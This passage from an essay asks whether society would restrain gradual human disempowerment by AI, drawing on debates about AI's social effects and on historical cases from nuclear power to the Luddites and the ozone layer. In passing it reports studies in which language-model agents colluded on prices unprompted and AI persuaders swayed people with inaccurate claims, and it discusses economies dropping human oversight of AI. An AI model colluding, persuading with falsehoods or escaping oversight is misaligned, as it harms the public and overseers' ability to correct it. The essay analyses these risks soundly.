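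Sceptics can also misjudge how far AI is from matching human abilities. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. Experts at a robotics conference in 2000 collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. Chatbots have since acquired the language skills, so Brown and Duguid's assessment is at least partly out of date.

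Brown and Duguid propose co-evolution instead of determinism, meaning that technology and society continually shape each other. They write that each "drives, restrains and accelerates change in the other," so restraint is only one of the three effects they name. Their example of the PalmPilot pocket computer shows amplification instead. It was easy to use, so many people bought one, so anyone with a problem could ask a friend, which made it even easier to use. Co-evolution is a good reason to distrust forecasts that leave people out, but we can't use it to predict whether people will restrain a technology or accelerate it.

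### Replicators and their surroundings

Joy was most afraid of things that copy themselves. Brown and Duguid answer that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. When they wrote, a tropical seaweed was spreading over the sea floor off France and California, but it needed a suitable habitat without predators, and the seaweeds it displaced couldn't organise against it. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. When its hosts are human, the survivors can also trace infections, change their habits and clean the water. Artificial replicators would begin weak and depend on specialised surroundings that people could control.

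This is a sensible answer to runaway nanotechnology. It also partly answers runaway software, since AI systems need chips, electricity and cooling, all of which people own. It is a much weaker answer to obsolescence. Controlling the environment works when people want to stop something, and nobody wanted the seaweed. But companies spend enormous sums to give AI systems the environment they need, because the systems are useful. In gradual disempowerment, the people who control that environment have reasons to keep extending it.

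### New institutions

Joy's main remedy was for conscientious scientists to refuse dangerous work. Brown and Duguid found this weak. They thought he had missed the larger remedy, social institutions, because the digital culture of the time admired individuals and despised institutions. They conceded that institutions are slow, but argued that slowness can be useful when speed is part of the problem, and that people can invent new institutions when old ones fail. Following the political scientist Robert Putnam, they recalled that Americans responded to the upheavals of the late 19th century with antitrust law and many new associations, including the Red Cross and the NAACP.

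They reject complacency. They say keeping technology under control will take "difficult collective decision making, and very hard work", and they want people to put as much energy into institutions as into technology. They also warn that exaggerated fear can do damage, for example by making civil liberties look like a luxury.

Brown and Duguid say that people can restore the balance if they organise, not that it will return by itself. This is a weaker claim than a prediction and easier to defend, but it leaves open whether people will organise in time and whether they'll still have the means to do it.

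### Could machines survive a committee meeting?

Brown and Duguid thought robots' greatest handicap was their lack of a social life. They half-jokingly wrote that before machines became a threat to society, they would need to hold their own in debates, classes and committee meetings, sing in choirs, join unions, make laws, organise a cartel or call a constitutional convention. The 2001 version of the list adds designing a lab and reaching an agreement, and specifies that the machines would have to do all this "among themselves".

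AI systems can now do some of the collaborative work of a research lab. In *The Virtual Lab of AI Agents Designs New SARS-CoV-2 Nanobodies* (2025), Swanson and colleagues had one AI agent act as lead scientist and others as specialists and a critic. The agents held team meetings, chose their tools and designed 92 small antibody fragments against the coronavirus, two of which looked promising in tests. People set the goal, gave general feedback and did the physical experiments.

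As for the cartel, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had AI agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Chatbots can only partly do what a student does in a class. They absorb a vast amount during training and can use a textbook they are given, but unlike students, they don't ordinarily keep what they learn from one conversation to the next.

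No legislature gives a machine a vote, so AI cannot pass laws, but it can write them. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it.

That division of labour exposes a problem with the list, which is a good test for Joy's robot species but not for machines that work inside human institutions. The robot species would need a society of its own, but a machine can help make people obsolete while working for human employers, who already have votes, contracts and legal standing. It can do the work of people who might have joined a union without having to join one itself.

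### Entering a debate

Social correction depends on debate, because somebody has to persuade people before they can strike, legislate or found an association. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers, several of them at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

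In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a persuader, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. They were randomly assigned either a person or an AI system as the persuader and weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The table shows how much more agreement shifted in the persuasion groups than in the control group.

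| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The human side had several advantages. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost the second experiment, even though 43 of them had spent another eight hours beforehand with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

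Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The faster AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

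In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

However, the effects faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single chat therefore does little lasting damage to independence of mind, although nobody has yet measured the effect of years of daily chats.

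The participants were also paid volunteers, reading text from a stranger. A campaign has to get people to talk to its chatbot, and many would close the window. The participants' friends, or a doctor they trust, might have been more persuasive than the debaters.

Even with those limits, the study weakens the argument that society will correct course by talking things over. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive power could go to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them. A company could give both sides of a dispute equal access and still tilt the result by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and protest groups against richer opponents. Brown and Duguid might find the slowed-down AI somewhat reassuring, because a speed limit is the sort of control over the environment that they recommended,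 but someone would have to impose it on campaigns that gain by ignoring it.

### Slow diffusion

The best-known modern argument similar to Brown and Duguid's is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its effects will take decades to work through the economy. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

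Their main reason is the gap between a capability and its use. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, trace AI from invention to innovation to diffusion. Language models are an invention. A code editor built on one is a product, and a better model doesn't guarantee a useful product. Some individuals then start making simple apps with the editor, and only later do people and organisations change how they work around it. In Jotwell, an online journal where law professors recommend new work, a reviewer stresses that the later stages move at human speed and that buying more chips can't speed them up.

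Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying, checking and supervising what AI systems do. If so, firms would still need people, and the implicit alignment that Kulveit and his co-authors describe would partly survive. This depends on supervision remaining worth its cost, and a competitor might cut it to save money.

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that the social effects of a technology are hard to predict from the technology alone. AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which chatbots seem to feed users' delusions, surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted hadn't materialised by September 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. These reports are evidence that campaigns use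 AI, not that it affects results, so the guide's point about elections may well still hold, but it needs checking again after each election.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) complain that writers about artificial general intelligence treat it less as a technology than as an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, which will dissolve human institutions and leave pure progress behind. In 2001, Brown and Duguid called this habit "endism", and their examples included predictions of the end of the book, the city and the nation-state.

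*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too quickly from AI's gradual effects that it resembles past technologies. The reply is right about the logic, since a change can be slow and still be of a new kind. The point matters even more for gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition. Slow diffusion gives people time to build institutions, but it doesn't determine where the process ends, and a slow process may alarm nobody until it is far along.

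Researchers also disagree about how to use the time. According to Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor think new laws against the catastrophic harms of advanced AI would be premature because legislators would aim at the wrong targets. Waiting is reasonable if people can still legislate effectively later. But if their influence shrinks in the meantime, as Kulveit and his co-authors expect, waiting for better information has a drawback that Narayanan and Kapoor don't account for.

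### Jedlička's missing mechanisms

Petr Jedlička's complaint that scenarios of gradual decline contain only amplifying feedback is part of a wider sociological criticism. He thinks they describe a society that watches its own decline and does nothing. He expects attempts at serious revolt and describes several mechanisms that could change the course of events.

One possible restraint is how people interpret AI, because they respond to what they believe it is doing, whether or not they're right. If workers blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused, their anger at AI will still have consequences. These beliefs then lead to organised action. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. He notes that many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier victims of automation did.

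Institutions widen the range of possible outcomes. Early choices, such as which data to train on or whether to publish a model for anyone to use, can become hard to reverse. Europe, the United States and China have different laws and habits, so AI will spread through them at different speeds. The European Union's social protections may absorb a shock that causes turmoil elsewhere.

The last group of mechanisms is psychological. Jedlička describes an experiment in which young children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Other people may resist a machine because they feel it is taking away their freedom to choose, a reaction psychologists call reactance. Jedlička imagines that politics could eventually divide between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or affections depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost out because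 of it.

He calls the most dramatic possibility a social singularity. This is a break in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, a supposed threshold beyond which AI progress transforms everything. The social break could come first and might prevent the technological singularity altogether. It has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest doesn't qualify.

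These mechanisms make a smooth slide into obsolescence less likely, but they don't all push towards human control. Jedlička's paper therefore gives more reason to think the future is unpredictable than to think it is safe. Early choices could lock AI in. Children who love their robots may grow up to defend them, and a wealthy bloc of AI-loyalists could defeat its opponents. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns, citing survivorship bias, that societies' frequent success in correcting themselves doesn't guarantee they will manage it with machines cleverer than they are.

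The writers' strike shows where he and Kulveit's group differ. After 148 days, the writers won a contract that stops studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. The negative feedback worked, but Kulveit's group could point out that the studios still needed writers.

### When one institution has to rescue another

If people lose economic power, they might use politics to recover it, and if politics fails, cultural pressure might correct the political system. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these systems can influence each other for or against human interests, depending on which party is stronger. A government can tax a harmful industry, but the industry can also pay lobbyists to rewrite the tax. Cultural movements have both ended legal discrimination and justified it.

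A little algebra makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose AI directly costs people 10 points of economic influence. Each point they lose in the economy costs them $a$ points in politics, and each point they lose in politics costs them a further $b$ points in the economy. The total economic loss is then

$$\frac{10}{1 - ab}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, the loss grows from 10 points to about 13 and stops there. If both are 0.9, it grows to about 53. If $ab$ reaches 1, it continues until no influence is left. But if economic losses make voters angry and attentive, people might gain half a point of influence in politics for each point they lose in the economy. Then $a$ is −0.5 and, with $b$ still at 0.5, the total loss is 8 points.

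Brown and Duguid, like Jedlička, in effect assume that $a$ will often be negative. Kulveit and his co-authors expect it to turn positive as machines replace taxpayers and soldiers, because angry voters will have less to bargain with. Nobody has measured either number. Even in the hopeful case, politics repairs only part of the damage.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that using one social system to fix problems in another tends to shift the burden onto the first. Payments that replace lost wages leave people dependent on the state, and if the state also protects them from manipulative AI culture, it gains power over what they may read and say. Giving voters more control over the state would help, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to whatever shapes voters' opinions.

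Kulveit returned to this pattern in a blog post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. He noticed that people who propose solutions tend to place the hard part outside the system they're discussing, much as a trickster in a shell game keeps the pea away from the cup you lift. An economist might leave redistribution to the state, for instance, while a political scientist relies on a well-informed public and a media scholar hopes for regulation. Each is being reasonable about their own subject, but the hard part remains unaddressed. A "flinch" is when someone comes close to the uncomfortable conclusion and then turns away from it. Kulveit presents all this as his personal impression, not as a finding his co-authors share.

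A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* objected that people are usually short-sighted but do sometimes consider the consequences and act against their immediate incentives. That's true, and the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals is a good example. Saying that people flinch from the argument doesn't answer this objection, since people can turn away from an argument because it frightens them or because they think it's wrong.

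The shell game is the more useful half because it gives a fair test for any proposed remedy. Its proponents must name the institution that would rescue people and explain what would keep it on their side. The institution need not be perfect. Shifting a burden onto a state with working courts and elections is better than leaving it with people who have no income, even if the state then needs watching. Several half-reliable institutions can also be safer than one, provided that the same pressure doesn't weaken them all at once. Kulveit and his co-authors think the pressure to adopt AI would do so, since every firm and government gains something by adopting it.

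### Ten economies

Variety could also help. Countries differ in their laws, religions and tastes, and some will surely decide to keep people in charge. Even if most of the world made a mistake, an alternative would survive somewhere.

Variety preserves alternatives, but competition selects among them. Imagine ten economies of equal size. Nine keep people in charge of important decisions and grow 2% a year. The tenth drops human oversight and grows 10%. It becomes as large as the other nine combined when

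$$\left(\frac{1.10}{1.02}\right)^t = 9$$

which takes about 29 years. If it grows 30% a year, it takes about 9. Nobody in the nine careful economies has become poorer. After 29 years each of them is almost 80% richer than at the start, but together they have gone from nine tenths of the world's output to half.

Variety may make it more likely that some country loses oversight of AI. If each of ten countries independently has a 90% chance of keeping oversight, the chance that all ten keep it is about 35%. A wider variety of policies also raises the chance that at least one country is reckless, just as it raises the chance that at least one is careful.

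The example depends heavily on how much faster the tenth economy grows. If dropping oversight raises its growth only from 2% to 3%, it needs about 225 years to match the other nine combined. Dropping oversight may not raise growth at all, because unsupervised systems make expensive mistakes. If the tenth economy grows 10% a year but a disaster destroys half its output every ten years, it needs about 355 years.

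Narayanan and Kapoor's essay cites self-driving cars as a market where careful companies did better. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi business. Waymo, a more cautious rival, kept growing. But that accident was plain to see and a regulator was ready to act, whereas a bank or ministry that slowly loses the ability to understand its own software might never have an accident to prompt a response.

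The nine countries could also refuse to trade with the tenth. At the start they make up 90% of its possible market, and they may control something it needs. For example, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Trade barriers work best early, before the tenth country can make its own machines. A treaty could remove the temptation altogether, if the signatories could detect cheating.

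A country with a larger economy does not automatically rule one with a smaller economy, either. The United States produces more than ten times as much as Canada, yet Canadians still make their own laws. Canada is protected by its alliances and by the profit the United States makes from trading with it. A country with no allies and nothing its neighbour wants would be less secure.

The nine might also see the tenth pulling ahead and copy it before it overtakes them. Variety would then disappear without anybody being conquered or even threatened. The same thing can happen much faster among companies in one country, since a firm that falls behind can go bankrupt within a few years.

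### Does AI make culture more uniform?

All this assumes that alternatives exist. If most people use a few similar AI systems to write, brainstorm and look things up, culture may become less varied.

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some had no help, and others could get one or several ideas from an AI model. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be better on average, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with, but those stories also resembled one another more. Because the AI improved their own stories, individual writers had no reason to stop using it, even though the collection lost some of its variety.

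AI may reduce cultural variety more in some groups than in others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people from India and the United States write about subjects such as their favourite food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American style. They also saved the Americans more effort, presumably because the Americans had to correct them less.

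Using several companies' models may not help much. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as a river or a weaver. The models differ more on political subjects. Jedlička notes that some Chinese models refuse sensitive questions, and that Elon Musk promoted his company's Grok as an "anti-woke" chatbot. But governments and owners chose these differences, not users.

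The evidence is mixed. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment in which more than 800 people suggested new uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier suggestions. When many of those earlier suggestions came from an AI model, the group's ideas became more varied, though no more creative. Participants could try to differ from the AI's suggestions, whereas the writers in the story experiment had been offered a starting point. The effect of AI on variety seems to depend as much on how people use the systems as on what the systems produce.

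These were also short tasks that strangers did for pay. A novelist who works on a book for three years has more time to reject the AI's first idea, and more reason to, since readers don't need another book built on the same idea. None of the experiments measured whether a whole country's books, songs or political opinions have become more alike. Of these, political opinions matter most for restraint, because a culture needs some people who think differently about AI and can still get a hearing.

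## Did balance return after earlier disruptive technologies?

Brown and Duguid base much of their confidence in society on history. Nuclear power, genetically modified crops and Malthus's predicted famine all turned out differently than forecasters expected. Economists usually add the Industrial Revolution, when machines destroyed whole trades and wages later rose far above their old level. Some kind of balance returned in most of these cases, but it sometimes took longer than a working life, and it's often doubtful that anyone's warning helped.

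### Nuclear power

In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat people's homes and that typewriter-sized reactors would power their cars. According to Brown and Duguid, experts in 1974 still expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century. The country ended up with about 100.

The figure of 4,000 probably overstates how wrong most forecasters were. A typical reactor on order in 1974 had a capacity of about one gigawatt, so 4,000 would have had roughly five times the capacity of all American power stations in 2000. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article by Gielecki and Hewlett for the government's energy statistics agency, cites an official 1972 forecast of 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. Actual nuclear capacity in 1994 was 99 gigawatts, so even this forecast was at least eight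 times too high.

Utilities also abandoned plants they had chosen to build. In March 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission counted 44 licensed reactors, 54 under construction and 109 on order, for a total of 207. In 1991 the United States had 111 operable reactors.

In their first reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid credit nuclear power's slowdown to environmentalists, protesters, worried neighbours, concerned scientists, regulators and treaties, without mentioning cost. Their longer version adds shortage of money, technical problems and the interests of coal and gas producers, which deserve a good deal of the credit. American utilities placed their last reactor order of that era in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Demand for electricity had been growing more slowly since the mid-1970s, so they needed fewer new plants of any kind. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear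 Power*, using cost data up to 1976, already describes the industry's history as a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story".

The effects of protest and cost are hard to separate, because a lawsuit or a new safety rule can delay a nuclear plant while its owner pays interest on the loans. After Three Mile Island, regulators made utilities change equipment and shut some reactors until they complied. State officials also stopped guaranteeing that utilities could recover the cost of a new plant from customers. But Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) examined five decades of American construction costs and found that over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. Protesters therefore helped to stop a programme that was already in financial trouble.

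France had large protests too, but its government responded to the 1973 oil crisis by building more than 50 reactors, which still supply most of the country's electricity. The French state owned the utility and could borrow cheaply, while American utilities had to persuade investors and state officials one plant at a time.

The American nuclear slowdown also did harm. Customers and investors paid for half-built plants, and power stations more than doubled the electricity they made from coal between 1973 and 2000. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting nuclear accidents. Any judgment about whether society corrected itself should include those deaths.

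The slowdown in nuclear power also wasn't permanent. At the end of 2024 the world had 417 working reactors and 62 under construction, according to *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*, a summary by the Spanish industry body Foro Nuclear. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had raised its long-term projections five years in a row. World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections* mentions demand from technology companies as one reason. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island, next to the one that partly melted down, to match the consumption of its data centres. The owner had closed that reactor in 2019 because it was losing money. If weak demand was a major cause of the slowdown, it isn't surprising that new demand is reversing it.

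### Genetically modified crops

In the late 1990s, agricultural biotechnology looked unstoppable to both supporters and opponents. Within a few years, protesters in India had attacked seed companies, buyers in Asia were threatening boycotts, and European governments had put up legal barriers. American farmers had trouble with StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had approved only as animal feed but that turned up in human food. Brown and Duguid report that licensing StarLink earned its maker less than $1 million, while dealing with the contamination was costing hundreds of millions. They quote a supporter who said in January 2001 that food biotechnology "is dead".

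Genetically modified crops kept spreading despite an early setback. Farmers planted about 53 million hectares of them in 2001 and more than 200 million in 2024. More than 90% of the maize, soybeans and cotton in the United States is now genetically modified, and Brazil and Argentina also grow large amounts. Brown and Duguid had accused futurists of extrapolating too quickly from a technology's early success, but the supporter they quoted made the same mistake with the early setback.

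The opposition lasted in Europe. The European Union allows farmers to grow only one genetically modified crop, a maize grown mostly in Spain. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban farmers from growing even approved crops, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. But Europe imports millions of tonnes of modified soya every year to feed its pigs and chickens. Shoppers could refuse products labelled as modified, but few asked what farm animals had been fed.

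Warnings clearly affected the adoption of genetically modified crops, because Europe and the Americas had access to the same seeds and made different choices. It is less clear that the warnings prevented much harm. Scientific reviews have not found that approved modified foods are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones, although weeds have become resistant to the herbicides farmers use with modified crops. Delay may also have hurt some people. Researchers developed rice with added vitamin A around 2000, but the Philippines did not allow farmers to grow it until 2021, and a court there stopped it in 2024.

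Europe could afford to refuse genetically modified maize. Farmers who do without it lose some yield or spend more on pest control, and European farmers also have subsidies and tariffs to protect them. If adopting AI brought a much larger advantage, a lasting division between adopters and refusers would be harder to maintain, as in the example of the ten economies.

### Engels' pause

The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case of machines replacing human work on a large scale. In 1845, Friedrich Engels published an account of the English working class in which industrialists grew rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named the period after him and reported that British output per worker rose by 46% from 1780 to 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and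 real wages by 123%.

By these figures, output per worker grew by about 177% between 1780 and 1900, and wages by about 150%. Wages had almost caught up, but only after 120 years. Allen estimates that real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, so someone who started work in 1800 could have spent a whole career without seeing them rise. The labour share fell from about 60% of national income in the late 18th century to around half, and recovered by about 1900.

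Allen explains the recovery through investment. New machines raised the profit rate from about 10% to over 20%, and factory owners saved much of their profit and built more factories. Around the middle of the century, the supply of capital caught up with what the new technology required, and wages began to rise with productivity. This is negative feedback, since high profits paid for the investment that later raised wages. But more factories raise wages only if they need more workers, and Trammell and Patel expect that they no longer will once machines can operate other machines.

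Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, thinks the pause was much milder. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he uses newer data to estimate that output per worker grew by about 38% between 1780 and 1840. He also calculates that wages rose by 18%, rather than 12%, using Allen's own price index. Other historians' wage series show gains of 35% and 46.5%, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

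The larger disagreement is about the labour share, which Crafts finds hardly changed. If a mill pays a weaver 10 shillings a week and sells her cloth for 20, wages are half of the revenue. If competition then pushes the price down to 16 shillings and her pay stays the same, wages are 62.5% of the revenue. But she is no better off if she spends her pay on bread and rent and their prices haven't fallen. Workers could therefore keep their share of what the economy produced while their living standards lagged behind. Allen measured the share using the prices workers paid, while Crafts uses the prices of everything Britain produced, which is the right measure for this purpose.

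If Crafts is right, the period is a poor example of machines enriching owners at workers' expense. The main problem was that productivity grew slowly, by a little under 0.4% a year before 1830. This makes the period less frightening as a precedent, but also less useful for predicting the effects of a technology that replaces labour quickly.

### Weavers and Luddites

Averages don't show what happened to handloom weavers, who made cotton cloth at home. Machines helped them at first. In the 1780s, spinning mills produced so much cheap yarn that demand for weavers rose, and their number grew from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. In the best years, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

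Allen (2017) argues in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that the prosperity of home weaving led to its destruction. The more a weaver earned, the more a manufacturer could save with a machine, so even a rather poor power loom became worth developing. Power looms wove about 5% of Britain's cotton cloth around 1815 and 95% around 1845. The weavers' wages rose and then collapsed, much as wages do in Korinek and Suh's model.

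The weavers' average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Prices didn't fall nearly as fast, so the weavers' real wages more than halved. By the 1830s many seem to have worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for even less. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds from 1818 to 1825, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

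Power looms probably caused only part of the fall in handloom weavers' pay before 1820. Britain had about 14,000 power looms that year, and in the first decade of the century they had worked hardly faster than handlooms. Weaving was easy to learn, so people kept entering the trade even as pay fell, and demand slumped after the Napoleonic Wars. But by the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to 15 times as much as a weaver at home, and the handloom trade had no chance of recovering.

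There were still more than 200,000 of these weavers in the early 1830s, although in a textbook labour market they would have moved to better jobs. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and they preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. No other industry nearby was growing fast enough to absorb so many people. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory discipline after a lifetime of setting their own hours and working beside their families.

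In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery didn't reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book admitting that it could, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, though they concede that nobody has identified when he changed his mind.

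The Luddites had reacted earlier and more violently. Between March 1811 and February 1812, according to The Victorian Web, stocking knitters around Nottingham smashed about a thousand machines, and attacks spread to the woollen and cotton districts. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent 12,000 to 14,000 soldiers. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* puts the number of hangings at 60 to 70, while Klein, writing for the History Channel, puts it at about two dozen. The main wave was over by the end of 1812, which EBSCO, a reference publisher, attributes partly to the repression and partly to an improving economy.

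People resisted, but this didn't save their trades. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the recovery to new kinds of work, such as jobs on the railways, in machine repair and in offices, together with wider voting rights and stronger unions. In Allen's model, investment alone raises wages. The dates support Allen's account of how the recovery began, since wages started to grow around 1840 and large numbers of working men gained the vote only in 1867. Politics probably mattered more for later improvements, including safer factories and limits on child labour. In both accounts, employers still needed workers. The recovery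 came too late to help most of the ruined weavers.

### Did Malthus help to prevent famine?

In 2000, Brown and Duguid wrote that Malthus had "helped prevent" the future he predicted by alerting society to the danger. A year later, they instead credited rising farm output and city life, which reduced both the need and the social pressure for large families. The second explanation is better. Farmers ploughed the American prairies for profit, as did the railway and steamship companies that carried their grain to Europe, and few of them can have been responding to Malthus's warning.

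Malthus's forecast was plausible for the world he knew. Crafts cites estimates that the pre-industrial British economy could support population growth of a little under 0.5% a year without falling wages. Between 1770 and 1820, population grew by 1.13% a year. On past experience, this should have pushed real wages down by about 25% by 1820, but they rose by about 12%. Technological progress was slow, but it offset the population pressure Malthus had identified.

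Malthus opposed relief for the poor because he thought it encouraged them to have children, and the harsh English Poor Law of 1834 reflected that view. Charles Trevelyan, the official who oversaw relief during the Irish famine of the 1840s, had studied at the college where Malthus taught. Potato blight caused the food shortage, and about a million people died. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Brown and Duguid quote, wrote that the Malthusian way of thinking "has much blood on its hands", but historians disagree about how much any economic doctrine contributed to the government's meagre response.

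A later warning about food is more likely to have helped than Malthus's. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told the British Association that the world would run short of wheat within a few decades unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber showed how to do it in 1909, and a factory was using his process by 1913. Chemists had other reasons to try, since nitrogen compounds are also needed for explosives and the profits were obvious. Still, Crookes told people who could solve the problem what they needed to invent, whereas Malthus mainly told the poor to marry later.

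### The ozone layer and the millennium bug

The clearest example of a warning that prevented harm is the one about the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the layer. In 1985, British scientists reported a large hole in it over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Later amendments required countries to phase them out.

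The Montreal Protocol dealt with the competitive pressure that makes restraint difficult. Its members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so no country could profit by supplying everyone else. Poorer countries had more time to comply, and a fund paid for much of their switch to substitutes. A few chemical companies made most of the gases, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

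Biggs's test, whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome, is unusually easy to apply to CFCs. Researchers led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which nobody regulated them, and about two thirds of its ozone was gone by 2065. The real ozone layer should recover by about 2040 over most of the planet and 2066 over Antarctica, according to a United Nations assessment, so even this success will have taken more than 90 years from the first warning.

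The millennium bug, or Y2K, is a more ambiguous case. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The United States alone spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Brown and Duguid briefly mention Y2K as a consequence that society prevented. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less to prepare and also had few serious problems.

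That comparison suggests that some of the money was wasted, but it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. Countries that started late relied less on old computers and could install software that others had already repaired. Faults that were missed could do real damage. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

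### When people corrected course in time

CFCs and two-digit years in software were easier to replace because nobody had to give up much. Refrigerators kept working with other gases. The Y2K problem required millions of computer owners to act, but organisations that ignored it risked breaking their own payrolls, so they had selfish reasons to fix it. The harm from CFCs fell on everyone, but having only a few producers made regulation much easier.

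It also matters whether people can see the harm. Newspapers could print a picture of the ozone hole, but leaded petrol did its damage invisibly, by slightly impairing the brains of millions of children. The physician Alice Hamilton and others warned against it in 1925, soon after companies began selling it. Manufacturers spent decades funding reassuring research. The United States didn't start phasing it out until the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. A slow loss of human influence would be more like the damage from lead than like the ozone hole, because no single day's change would look alarming.

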